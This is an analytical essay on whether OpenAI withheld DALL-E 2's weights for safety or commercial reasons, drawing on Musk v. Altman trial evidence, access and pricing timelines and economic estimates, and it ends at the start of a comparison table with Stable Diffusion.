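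OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a post to show that Musk had accepted this plan, but cut the quotation off just before the remark about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted the whole sentence and concluded that OpenAI's openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. That is a fair reading of the remark, but it leaves out that Sutskever gave safety, not self-interest, as his reason for becoming less open later.

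The email is weak evidence about DALL-E 2 because Sutskever wrote it more than six years earlier and used "AI" to mean something far more capable than an image generator. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer used it mainly against Musk. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, the lawyer brought up Musk's "yup" and asked him whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model, Grok. Musk answered, "No, but it will."

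Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, made a competitive argument for secrecy in a January 2018 message. He warned that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, and that continuing to publish its research might help Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk passed these views on to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, so OpenAI's leaders knew the argument four years before DALL-E 2. But Karpathy no longer spoke for OpenAI, and he thought its most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla.

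In 2016 Brockman told Musk that he saw nothing wrong with companies keeping AI proprietary. He wrote that it was "fine to make money off this stuff" and that OpenAI might earn revenue itself one day.

The last of this evidence from before DALL-E 2 is a set of text messages that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent in October 2020. Musk had complained in public that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed "the opposite of open". Altman replied that OpenAI could not keep up with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that getting the money from Microsoft involved the least compromise. He said OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 but could still "release our work ourselves", and gave access through the API as an example.

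So Altman was already using "release" for hosted access, and OpenAI was willing to let one paying partner hold weights that it would not publish. A company worried about misuse might do the same, because it can choose its partner and set conditions, as OpenAI did in its contracts with Microsoft. But Altman gave Musk a financial explanation for the arrangement. He had reason to, since Musk was complaining about the Microsoft deal and nobody in the exchange asked why the public could not have the weights.

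### Testimony about personal motives

Brockman's deposition is direct testimony that a decision-maker at OpenAI had mixed motives. Musk's lawyers asked him about a diary entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" In the extract that Heath published, Brockman said he had been thinking about what would motivate him financially if OpenAI set up a for-profit company. He testified that the mission was his primary consideration, but that the money "definitely mattered".

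Brockman's admission about money deserves more weight than his claim about the mission, because anyone accused of betraying a charity would be expected to make that claim. But he was talking about a new corporate structure, and a person who hopes to become rich from a company can still have other reasons for a particular release decision.

Altman, by contrast, told Musk by text message in October 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. If commercial considerations influenced him that year, they probably had more to do with the company's funding and its lead over rivals than with any shares of his own.

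### The messages of 2022

By 2022 OpenAI's leaders were discussing openness as a way to compete with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In the texts that Heath published, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability".

Murati agreed that OpenAI was missing an opportunity. She wanted to bring its technology to as many developers as possible and set the standards they used, which she thought would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she said that rushing something out within weeks "at any cost", because OpenAI had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model, was "not in line at all with my motivations". She did not say in the extract whether safety was one of them.

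The texts do not name the model OpenAI was thinking of releasing. It may have been a language model, since Altman was proposing to release one in October and also wanted to do so before Stability did. If it was an image model, the exchange would be much more relevant here, because it would show OpenAI's leaders considering an open release of something like DALL-E 2. There is no way to tell without an exact date or the surrounding messages.

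Altman made the competitive argument for openness most fully in an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. Altman wanted to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that the release would help to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

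This departed from OpenAI's public case for hosting GPT-3 in 2020, since Altman was now proposing to put a model of similar ability on people's own computers. In the passage Willison quoted, Altman's reasons are competitive, though he may also have had good reason to worry less about misuse by then. OpenAI had watched people use GPT-3 for two years, and Meta had released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, so the marginal risk was smaller.

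### How openness can serve a business

Giving away a model can make commercial sense when a rival depends on selling something similar. Investors are less likely to fund a start-up whose main product anyone can download for free. The company that gives the model away loses some sales too, so the strategy works best with an older model that earns little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $10 million a year by renting out an old model and $50 million from a new one. Publishing the old model's weights would cost it $8 million in lost customers but prevent a rival from raising money and taking $12 million of the new model's sales, leaving the company $4 million ahead. Publishing the new model's weights would put the whole $50 million at risk. A company acting purely on commercial grounds could therefore publish one model's weights and withhold another's in the same week.

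A company interested in money may not always choose secrecy, so the models OpenAI did publish do not prove that money was unimportant to it. Critics and defenders of the DALL-E 2 decision both need to consider which models a company publishes and what it stands to lose by doing so.

In October 2022 DALL-E 2 was closer to the new model in the example. OpenAI had begun charging for it in July and had opened it to everyone only days before Altman wrote to the board. Publishing the weights could no longer pre-empt Stability, whose image model was already free to download. Altman's reasoning would have favoured releasing a language model like GPT-3 and withholding the DALL-E 2 weights, although he did not mention DALL-E 2 in the passage.

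The email is unusually authoritative because Altman ran OpenAI and was writing privately to the board, which could overrule him. He was trying to persuade the board, but that makes his choice of arguments more interesting, since he evidently expected a nonprofit's board to be receptive to a plan for weakening competitors.

The email is better evidence of why OpenAI was still withholding the weights in the autumn than of why it first withheld them in April 2022. Stability had not yet released Stable Diffusion in April, and a company may think differently about openness once it has a strong rival. OpenAI could have published the weights at any time after that, so its later reasons are also relevant.

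### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

A federal jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims on May 18, 2026, because he had missed the legal deadline for suing, which Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gave as three years. The nine jurors agreed in less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge had the final say. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with them and dismissed the case, Michigan Public reported.

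Musk's two remaining claims were that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and the deadline applied to both. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors therefore did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. They also did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors concluded Musk had known enough to sue years earlier. Because he had three years to sue and first did so in 2024, their finding means he knew enough by about 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

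The two sides did argue about open source. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the closing arguments, OpenAI answered the charge that it had violated an "open source" mission by saying it had publicly amended its certificate to remove that mission. KTVU's wording suggests that this happened in 2022. The amendment would show that OpenAI no longer wanted to be bound to publish its technology, but a company could want that freedom for safety or for profit.

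The verdict therefore did not establish OpenAI's motives. Even a ruling on the merits might not have done so, because the legal question was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duties to a charity. They could have broken or honoured those duties regardless of whether they withheld a model for safety or for money. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported, but an appeal would first have to overcome the finding that Musk sued too late.

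## How access to DALL-E 2 changed from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public in five steps during 2022 and shut it down in three steps between 2024 and 2026. It never published the weights. The 2022 figures in the table come from OpenAI's posts and press reports of what the company said.

| Date | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Reported use | Price | Safety evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
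| April 6, 2022 | About 400 people, half of them OpenAI staff | Not given | Free | Outside testers' findings |
| May 18, 2022 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | 3 million images since April | Free | Under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images flagged, about 30% of those confirmed |
| July 20, 2022 | 1 million people invited | Not given | Free allowance, then about 3.3 cents an image | Better filters and a test of diversity |
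| September 2022 | Anyone who signed up | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day | As in July | Better filters, no figures |
| November 3, 2022 | Developers too, through the API | 3 million users, 4 million images a day | 1.6 to 2 cents an image through the API | Built-in filters, no figures |
| April 2024 | API customers and people with unused credits | Not given | No new credits on the website | None |
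| May 2025 | API customers only | Not given | Up to 2 cents an image | None |
| May 12, 2026 | Nobody | None | Not for sale | None |

The current version of OpenAI's September post dates the preview to March and the beta to June, each a month too early. An archived copy, OpenAI (2022), gives April and July.

### The violation rate of May 2022

OpenAI supported the May expansion with a measured rate of misuse, the only one in its posts about the five steps. Jang reported that under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images were flagged, and that about 30% of those were confirmed as violations. The confirmed rate was therefore below 0.015%, or 15 per 100,000 images. Even if people had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, that would be at most 450 violations. OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

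The figure includes only the violations that someone or something noticed. The true rate depends on how many went unnoticed:

true rate = confirmed rate / share of violations detected

OpenAI did not publish the share of violations it detected. With a confirmed rate of 0.015%, the true rate would be 0.03% if OpenAI detected half of all violations, or 1.5% if it detected one in a hundred. OpenAI could have estimated this share by having reviewers check a random sample of images, including images nobody had flagged.

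The early users were also unusual because many were OpenAI's employees and their friends, who had good reason to follow the rules. OpenAI had asked them not to share photorealistic pictures with faces, so the publicly shared images probably included few of the riskiest kind. Breaking the rules also differs from causing harm. A picture of a ballot box broke the rules but might hurt nobody. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened looks harmless until someone presents it as news.

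Even at May's low rates, September's volume would produce up to 1,000 flags and 300 confirmed violations a day if people downloaded or shared every image they made.

The rate is even less useful for judging whether to release the weights, because it describes people who could lose their accounts and whose prompts were filtered. It may have been low because the safeguards worked, which would be a reason to keep the model on OpenAI's servers, or because few people wanted to misuse the model, which would make publishing the weights less dangerous. In 2019, OpenAI had treated a lack of observed misuse as a reason to publish GPT-2. In 2022, it treated a low violation rate as a reason to admit more users to DALL-E 2, but did not discuss what rate would justify releasing the weights.

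Worry about misuse or the company's reputation could explain the small preview and slow expansion, but so could limited computing power. Three million images in six weeks is about 70,000 a day, and by September users were making 28 times as many. Company officials feared that the servers would "melt down" if too many people used DALL-E 2 at once, according to the NPR story carried by Michigan Public.

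### One million invitations in July

OpenAI had been admitting 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2. On July 20, 2022, it announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks", and it began charging the same day.

OpenAI said that it now rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces and blocked attempts to depict public figures, and that its filters had become more accurate. The only new number it gave was about bias, not misuse. It reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after a change to how the system handled prompts. The company gave no new violation rate and did not explain why these safety improvements justified admitting people roughly a hundred times as fast.

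Demand may better explain the number of invitations. The Decoder reported Altman's statement that DALL-E had reached one million sign-ups, the same number as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI may have invited everyone who was waiting, although the invitation and sign-up figures are both round and the match could be a coincidence. By then, anyone could also use DALL-E mini, a free imitator that produced much worse pictures.

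A company worried about misuse could still have expanded access that much, because a filter that works well enough can check a million people's prompts as easily as a thousand people's. Human review is harder to expand. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that with a million new users, deeply troubling examples would eventually appear.

Most users could avoid paying, which fits both the revenue and the running-cost explanations. In September the average user made about 40 images a month and the free allowance covered about 60, so the price mainly affected heavy users. OpenAI also offered subsidised access to artists in financial need. It began charging and allowed commercial use on the same day, which fits poorly with the copyright and labour explanations.

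### Open sign-up and the API

When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, it again said that better filters had made this possible, but gave no figures. It also mentioned that several customers were already testing an API. The expansion is consistent with a safety motive if the filters had improved as much as OpenAI said, and with a revenue motive if the servers could now handle the demand.

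The API opened on November 3. In *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), OpenAI told developers that built-in filters, such as those for hate symbols and gore, would "handle the challenging aspects of moderation". Microsoft was adding DALL-E to its Bing search engine and to Designer, a new graphics app. Images at the largest size cost 2 cents each through the API, about 40% less than on the website.

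Images from the DALL-E 2 website carried a watermark, but VentureBeat reported that it was optional for API customers. The easiest explanation is commercial, because few businesses want another company's mark on their products. Concern about misuse or reputation is a weaker explanation, since a mark helps people recognise an AI-made picture and connects it to OpenAI's rules. The change may have reduced safety only slightly, as anyone can crop a picture. Still, OpenAI gave up one of the controls that hosting allowed, while keeping its accounts, filters and monitoring.

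VentureBeat also described plans by Mixtiles, a photo company and early API customer, to let people upload family portraits and restyle them. In July OpenAI had listed rejecting uploads with realistic faces as one of its protections against deception. A company that hosts a model can loosen such a rule when customers want that and tighten it again if it goes badly, but OpenAI could not have tightened it again after publishing the weights.

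### The models OpenAI did publish

OpenAI published the weights of several other models, including CLIP in January 2021, the small filtered version of GLIDE in December 2021, and the speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022. It later described CLIP and Whisper as state-of-the-art, so its releases were not limited to weak or outdated models.

*Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained a CLIP model on about 650 million image-caption pairs, froze it, and then trained DALL-E 2's two main networks around it. CLIP can score how well a picture fits a caption but cannot draw one itself, and hobbyists soon used the public version to steer other image generators. OpenAI could not reverse that release, which had already helped outsiders make pictures from text.

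OpenAI was more careful with GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues filtered people out of the training images and adjusted the filter to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures that contained them. An early version had missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden, so they replaced the model behind it. They then checked a separate batch of 1,024 images and found no misses. They also used the small model to generate images from 30,000 training captions, inspected those closest to the original pictures, and found no copies.

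OpenAI published a new CLIP model with GLIDE and filtered its training data too, although it had already released unfiltered versions of CLIP. In the researchers' tests, the new model did not make violent images or images of people noticeably better than the public versions did. Filtering made the small GLIDE model worse at drawing an orange triangle or a recycling symbol, which no one had meant to remove, probably because the model had less data to learn from.

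By December 2021 OpenAI had a tested way to publish an image generator with a limited risk of misuse. It could have trained a small DALL-E 2 without pictures of people and released that in 2022, but it did not. A company concerned only with safety might have made the same choice because it thought the small GLIDE already met researchers' needs, or that another round of training and testing was not worth the effort. A plan to sell DALL-E 2 would be a further reason not to teach others how to build on it.

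The table compares what OpenAI published with what it withheld. The ratings are judgements, made with the benefit of hindsight.

| Model | Weights | Potential for misuse | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Published | Low alone, higher when combined with an image generator | Low |
| First DALL-E's image generator | Withheld | Moderate, with mostly cartoonish pictures | Unclear in 2021 |
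| Full GLIDE | Withheld | High | Some, as the basis for a product |
| Small filtered GLIDE | Published | Low | Low |
| Text embedding models | Withheld | Low | High, sold through the API |
| DALL-E 2 | Withheld | High | High |
| Whisper | Published | Low | Some |

Most of these cases fit both explanations, because the riskier models were also the more valuable ones. Whisper and the embedding models are more useful for telling the two explanations apart.

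OpenAI's release of the Whisper weights favours the misuse explanation. Whisper turns speech into text, which does not help anyone make a fake photograph. OpenAI released the weights even though speech recognition is a marketable service, and *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, shows that it later offered transcription models through its API. But releasing weights can also serve a business. OpenAI told the NTIA that companies do so partly for their brand, for recruiting and to attract developers.

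OpenAI's embedding models are evidence for the commercial explanation. They turn text into lists of numbers that software can use for search, much as CLIP does for pictures and captions. They are about as hard to misuse as CLIP, but OpenAI sold access to them through its API and kept the weights private. However, OpenAI built its first embedding models from GPT-3, so it may have withheld their weights to avoid exposing that model.

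Neither commercial value nor potential for misuse predicts every decision about releasing weights. Commercial value is the better predictor for the models OpenAI was selling in 2022, because it withheld the weights of all of them: GPT-3, the embedding models, the programming model Codex and DALL-E 2. Potential for misuse is the better predictor for GLIDE, which was slow and not on sale, and whose public version OpenAI had deliberately weakened. The simplest rule that fits most of the table is that OpenAI published a model only when it expected little risk and little commercial loss. DALL-E 2 met neither condition, so its case doesn't show which mattered more.

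### The retirement of DALL-E 2

OpenAI withdrew DALL-E 2 from sale in two stages. In April 2024, when its successor DALL-E 3 was already available, OpenAI stopped selling credits on the website, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Will Close its First AI Image Generator DALL-E 2* (2024) reported. People with unused credits could spend them until May 1, 2025, or for a year after buying them.

After the website closed, developers could still buy DALL-E 2 images through the API for up to 2 cents each, the same price as in 2022, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Labs.openai website down despite may 1st deadline*. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI notified developers that it would remove DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. It did so on May 12, 2026, almost three years and ten months after DALL-E 2 went on sale.

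Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gave a later date, but it was for the end of a ChatGPT feature that was still called DALL-E, although newer models had replaced the technology behind it.

OpenAI had not published the DALL-E 2 weights by early December 2026, and no leaked copy seems to have surfaced. The model's retirement notice directs customers to OpenAI's GPT Image models, which are also available only through the company's services.

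Some people still wanted the old model. PetaPixel quoted Pau Garcia, who worked on a project that used DALL-E 2 to recreate people's memories. The team had chosen it for its flawed, dreamlike pictures, and Garcia was "really scared" that OpenAI would shut it down. With the weights, the team could have kept running the model on its own computers.

### What secrecy about a retired model reveals

Both main reasons for withholding the weights are now much weaker. Anyone can download stronger image models, such as FLUX.1, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in 2024. Someone who wants to make fake photographs would therefore gain little from DALL-E 2, and OpenAI no longer has DALL-E 2 sales to lose. Competitors would also learn little from the weights, since OpenAI published the design in 2022 and its GPT Image models work differently.

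OpenAI still has not released the DALL-E 2 weights, although the danger of misuse has passed and the model no longer earns revenue. This does not show that its warnings about misuse were insincere, since the same reasoning would imply that it never cared about revenue.

OpenAI may have other reasons for still keeping the weights private. Releasing them would take work, as releasing GLIDE did, and would bring little reward if better models are free. Copyright may also matter. OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the training data to stop the model from copying training images, a problem The Decoder described. But people with the weights could search without limits or supervision for any images the model still copies, and might find evidence for a lawsuit.

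OpenAI also treats DALL-E 2 much like its other retired models, which include DALL-E 3 and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For most of them, it recommends a newer hosted model. A general habit of not publishing the weights of old products would be enough to explain why DALL-E 2's weights are still unpublished, whatever OpenAI was thinking in April 2022. OpenAI does not withhold all weights, since it published two open-weight language models in 2025.

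Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that had cared only about misuse would have a 10% chance of publishing a retired model's weights, and one that had cared only about revenue would have a 5% chance. The chances of keeping the weights are then 90% and 95%, so keeping them raises the odds that the motive was revenue by a factor of only about 1.06. Publishing them would have doubled the odds that the motive was concern about misuse.

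Stability AI published a similar model in August 2022, which weakened the misuse argument for withholding DALL-E 2's weights. OpenAI still had a product to protect until it stopped selling DALL-E 2, so its conduct between those two events is more revealing of its motives.

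## Economic arguments that commercial interest explains closed release

According to the economic argument, making an image model costs more than copying one, so a company that needs revenue would keep the weights private whatever it thought about misuse. The argument does not rely on anyone's private messages.

### From training costs to private weights

A developer pays for researchers, training images and computing before it sells a single picture. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A rival that downloads them has no training costs to recover, so it can sell the same pictures for little more than it costs to run the model. The developer must then match that price or lose customers, and either way it struggles to earn back what it spent:

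profit = (price per image − running cost per image) × images sold − development cost

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10 million on a model, runs it for 1 cent an image, and sells a billion images at 3 cents each. It earns $20 million above its running costs, for a profit of $10 million. If it publishes the weights and competition pushes the price down to 1.1 cents, the same billion images earn only $1 million above running costs, and the developer loses $9 million.

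The argument assumes that customers would see a rival's service as interchangeable with OpenAI's, but some would pay more for a familiar name. OpenAI could also have published the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. That would have deterred established companies from opening a competing service, but would have done little to stop people who wanted to make fake photographs. OpenAI could therefore have protected its revenue from those companies without preventing misuse, but it did not choose this option. This is only weak evidence that revenue was not the sole motive, because hobbyists who might have bought images from OpenAI could legally have made them at home for free.

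OpenAI also published DALL-E 2's design, which a company determined to protect its lead might have kept secret. In March 2023, OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023). But a design is less useful to a competitor than the weights, because a competitor with only the design still has to pay for training.

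### The critics and their evidence

Alberto Romero made an early version of the argument in July 2022 in *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*, published in his AI newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He called the restricted launch "an amazing PR stunt" that showed OpenAI was still at the forefront of research. He also asked whether OpenAI would build a monopoly in image generation, as he thought it had with GPT-3. He considered only Google's models to be as good as DALL-E 2, and Google kept those private too.

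Romero thought free imitations could threaten such a monopoly. DALL-E mini had only 0.4 billion weights, but its users were making up to 50 million images a day, while DALL-E 2 users had made 3 million in six weeks. If the imitations improved, image generation could become a commodity, with companies competing mainly on price.

He also reported that Altman said "hopefully this summer, we'll do a product launch" on the day OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and that around the end of June the company asked some users what price per prompt would be too expensive, reasonable or a bargain. Altman's remark is the stronger evidence because it dates from the announcement.

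Romero did not think money was the whole explanation. He wrote that restricting access was better than carelessly opening a model whose harms nobody had analysed well, though he thought OpenAI should have done more. His claim that OpenAI refused to let university researchers study DALL-E 2 seems too strong, because outside researchers had tested it before launch and Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI planned to give some researchers access to the underlying model.

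Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, made the accusation more bluntly. In March 2023 he offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI, and urged them to "prioritise good outcomes over self interest", according to Mollman. Mostaque ran a competing company and was recruiting OpenAI's staff, so he had reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true. He offered no evidence about DALL-E 2.

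Sutskever's comments that week are better evidence. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for OpenAI's saying so little about how GPT-4 worked. This is credible because it was an awkward admission for the chief scientist of a company with a safety mission. However, he was talking about a language model 11 months after DALL-E 2's launch, and ChatGPT had transformed OpenAI's business in between. He also said safety would become a stronger reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

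Robert Grimm's *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* discusses who owns DALL-E 2 images, not why OpenAI withheld the weights. OpenAI at first claimed ownership of every image people made with DALL-E 2, but gave this up in November 2022, crediting better safety systems. Grimm suggests that competition from Stable Diffusion may have been the real reason, and cites Microsoft's investments to show how much was at stake, but he calls this "pure speculation". He has firmer grounds for doubting OpenAI's explanation, because customer support told him that the new terms also covered images made before the safety improvements.

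### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft's investments gave OpenAI a specific reason to keep its models private. In March 2018, before the first investment, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He wondered in an email whether OpenAI's donors knew, since he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing". GeekWire found the email among documents from *Musk v. Altman*.

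The fullest account of the later terms comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quoted. It is one side's account, and the verdict did not address its accuracy, but other court documents support parts of it.

| Date | Reported term or event | Basis | Before DALL-E 2's launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and gets exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence | Public announcement and court documents | Yes |
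| September 2020 | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 for Microsoft's own products | OpenAI's announcement | Yes |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more | Musk's lawyers and GeekWire | Yes |
| March 2021 | Microsoft may commercialise any OpenAI model developed during the agreement, and the two share the revenue | Musk's lawyers | Yes |
| 2022, month unknown | OpenAI needs $100 million in revenue to secure up to $10 billion | Musk's lawyers and Murati's testimony | Unknown |
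| Summer 2022 | Talks on the $10 billion begin | Musk's lawyers and GeekWire | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion | Public announcement | No |

The most relevant term is Microsoft's 2021 right to commercialise OpenAI's models, which excluded only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the filing is accurate, Microsoft had probably secured the right to sell DALL-E 2 before anyone outside had seen it. Publishing the weights would have let Amazon and Google offer the same model, and they would have gained some of the cloud business, which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had expected to be worth far more than Microsoft's capped return. Keeping models private continued to matter to the partnership. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models only in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft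 ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

While negotiating the 2021 deal, Altman emailed Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Founders often say such things to investors, but he wrote this 14 months before DALL-E 2, and the email does not depend on the lawyers' interpretation.

The reported terms gave OpenAI a reason to keep valuable models private, but none of them prohibited it from publishing weights. Microsoft could veto "Major Decisions", but the examples GeekWire gives are changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and mergers. OpenAI also published the small GLIDE model and Whisper after signing the 2021 deal.

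Murati, who was in charge of applied AI and partnerships, also described the $100 million condition cited by Musk's lawyers. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to meet the target to keep Microsoft's investment coming, and her notes described it as the goal people at the company cited most that year. Companies often set annual targets in January, which would put this one before DALL-E 2's launch, but neither source gives a month. If Microsoft set the condition after the launch, it could help explain why OpenAI kept the weights once it began selling images, but not why it withheld them in April.

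### How much money was at stake

DALL-E 2's prices allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI stood to lose. At the price OpenAI set in July 2022, $15 for 115 credits of four images each, an image cost about 3.3 cents. The price was the same in late September, as Heah reported in *DALL-E Removes Waitlist To Open Its Art-Generating AI Tool To All* (2022). By then, OpenAI said, people were making more than 2 million images a day. If they had paid for all of them, OpenAI would have earned:

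2 million × $0.0326 ≈ $65,000 a day, or about $24 million a year

Edits and variations returned only three images per credit, so they cost more per image. If every image had been an edit or variation, the total would have been about $32 million a year.

Free credits made the true figure lower, since they covered 200 images in a user's first month and 60 in each later month. The 1.5 million users in September made an average of about 40 images a month each, so OpenAI's income depended on a minority of heavy users.

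If a tenth of users had made 70% of the images, for example, each of them would have made about 280 a month and paid for 220. At the September volume, OpenAI would then have earned about $13 million a year. If those users were all in their first month, they would have paid for only 80 images each, and OpenAI would have earned about $5 million a year. Many users were new in September, so the lower figure may be closer for that month. By November, when OpenAI reported 4 million images a day, the most it could have earned at the website price had doubled to about $48 million a year.

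The September maximum was about a quarter of the $100 million target, and the two lower estimates were 5% and 13% of it. All are tiny next to Microsoft's $10 billion investment, or the $92 billion return it was aiming for in early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Income from images is therefore a fairly weak commercial motive by itself. A stronger motive is that DALL-E 2 could help persuade Microsoft that people would pay for OpenAI's models, and so secure far more money than the images earned.

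OpenAI did not have these figures in April 2022, and its expectations at the time matter more than its later sales. It may have hoped for much higher sales. Romero, who had a stock-photo subscription, thought DALL-E 2 would make such services obsolete, so OpenAI could have expected to take a good part of that market.

### Why the incentive does not settle the motive

OpenAI's commercial incentive to withhold the DALL-E 2 weights makes a commercial motive plausible. But it cannot show whether OpenAI would have published the weights without that incentive, because OpenAI may also have had other reasons to withhold them.

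Companies can also publish weights for commercial reasons. Stability AI raised $101 million in October 2022, two months after it published Stable Diffusion. Its investors may have cared more about the model's popularity than its openness, but the free release had helped make it popular. Mostaque's job offer shows that openness can also help with recruiting. Altman's 2022 email to the board about an open language model shows that he, too, saw a commercial use for openness.

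The economic argument therefore also depends on OpenAI having had more to lose than to gain from publishing this particular model. That was probably true in April 2022. DALL-E 2 was better than anything the public could download, and OpenAI hoped to sell access within months. A newcomer with no customers would have risked fewer sales and might have gained attention, staff and investors.

### Reputation

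Avoiding a scandal serves both safety and business. If people used DALL-E 2 to make fake photographs of a politician, they could mislead voters and embarrass OpenAI and Microsoft. Safety and business concerns are easier to tell apart when a picture might offend people but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Grimm's first request in July 2022 was for a painting of a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, an artist known for painting both popes and crucifixions. DALL-E 2 refused and warned him that he could lose his account.

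OpenAI's rules allowed only images suitable for children and banned all political and health content. Grimm concludes from this in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* that the company was protecting its reputation. That is plausible, but a company worried about disinformation might also ban all political images if its filters could not reliably detect the deceptive ones.

Reputation also gives a company a reason to withhold weights, because people may blame it for what others do with its model. Many people confused DALL-E mini, an imitation, with DALL-E 2, The Algorithmic Bridge reported, and OpenAI asked for a change of name "to avoid confusion". DALL-E mini became Craiyon. The request shows that OpenAI cared about what people associated with its name, but it could have been protecting its brand, its reputation for safety, or both.

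### Running cost

OpenAI may have charged for images simply to cover its costs. Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Is Opening DALL·E 2* that most of those costs were for computing. He thought this was why OpenAI sold credits instead of a monthly subscription, since credits track how much computing each customer uses.

At GLIDE's speed, generating 2 million images a day would need about 350 data-centre chips running continuously. Assuming each chip cost $2 an hour, OpenAI would have spent about $17,000 a day, or $6 million a year. This cost falls between the two lower revenue estimates, so DALL-E 2 could have made or lost money even before OpenAI paid for staff and training. The pricing survey suggests that OpenAI wanted to know how much it could charge, but a company trying to break even would need to know that too.

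Altman later gave a similar reason in private for charging for ChatGPT. According to GeekWire, he texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in January 2023 that the only real reason to hurry was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity". Running costs can explain the price of DALL-E 2, but not why OpenAI withheld the weights.

### Copyright

Mollman suggested legal liability as another possible reason for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, because developers train such models on material from the internet that may be under copyright. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, he did not reply. Artists were already suing three companies, including Stability AI, over image generators.

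Keeping weights private offers limited protection from such lawsuits, because the artists objected to companies using their work for training, which happens before any release. They also sued Midjourney, which had not published its weights. Published weights would let outsiders search more freely for copied pictures, but a list of the training images would directly show whose work OpenAI had used. Fear of lawsuits therefore better explains OpenAI's refusal to name its sources than its decision to withhold the weights.

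## Comparison with Stable Diffusion, whose weights were released

In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator roughly as capable as DALL-E 2. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that one crucial difference between the two was that Stability AI "released the whole thing".

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were similar systems that appeared less than five months apart, but only Stable Diffusion's weights were released. Comparing them is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on OpenAI's concern about misuse. If the concern was sound, people should have abused Stable Diffusion more than DALL-E 2. But OpenAI and Stability AI also used different training data and tested their models differently, so a difference in abuse could have causes other than the release of the weights.

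### How Stability AI released its model

Stability AI first released the weights to researchers, who had to apply for them. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that the model ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card and made a 512-by-512-pixel image in a few seconds. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. At that rate, they made more images in two days than DALL-E 2's users made in the first six weeks of its preview.

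Someone leaked the researcher-only weights a few days before the public release on August 22, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who criticised both companies in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A developer that lets a limited group download a model depends on every member to keep it private.

Stability AI relied on a licence and a filter for the public release. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said the licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The filter checked finished pictures and was on by default, but it ran on the user's computer, and Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust it. The company could not see what people made with their copies, so it had little chance of enforcing the licence.

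The table shows how the two releases differed, and which differences follow from publishing the weights.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 | Result of publishing the weights? |
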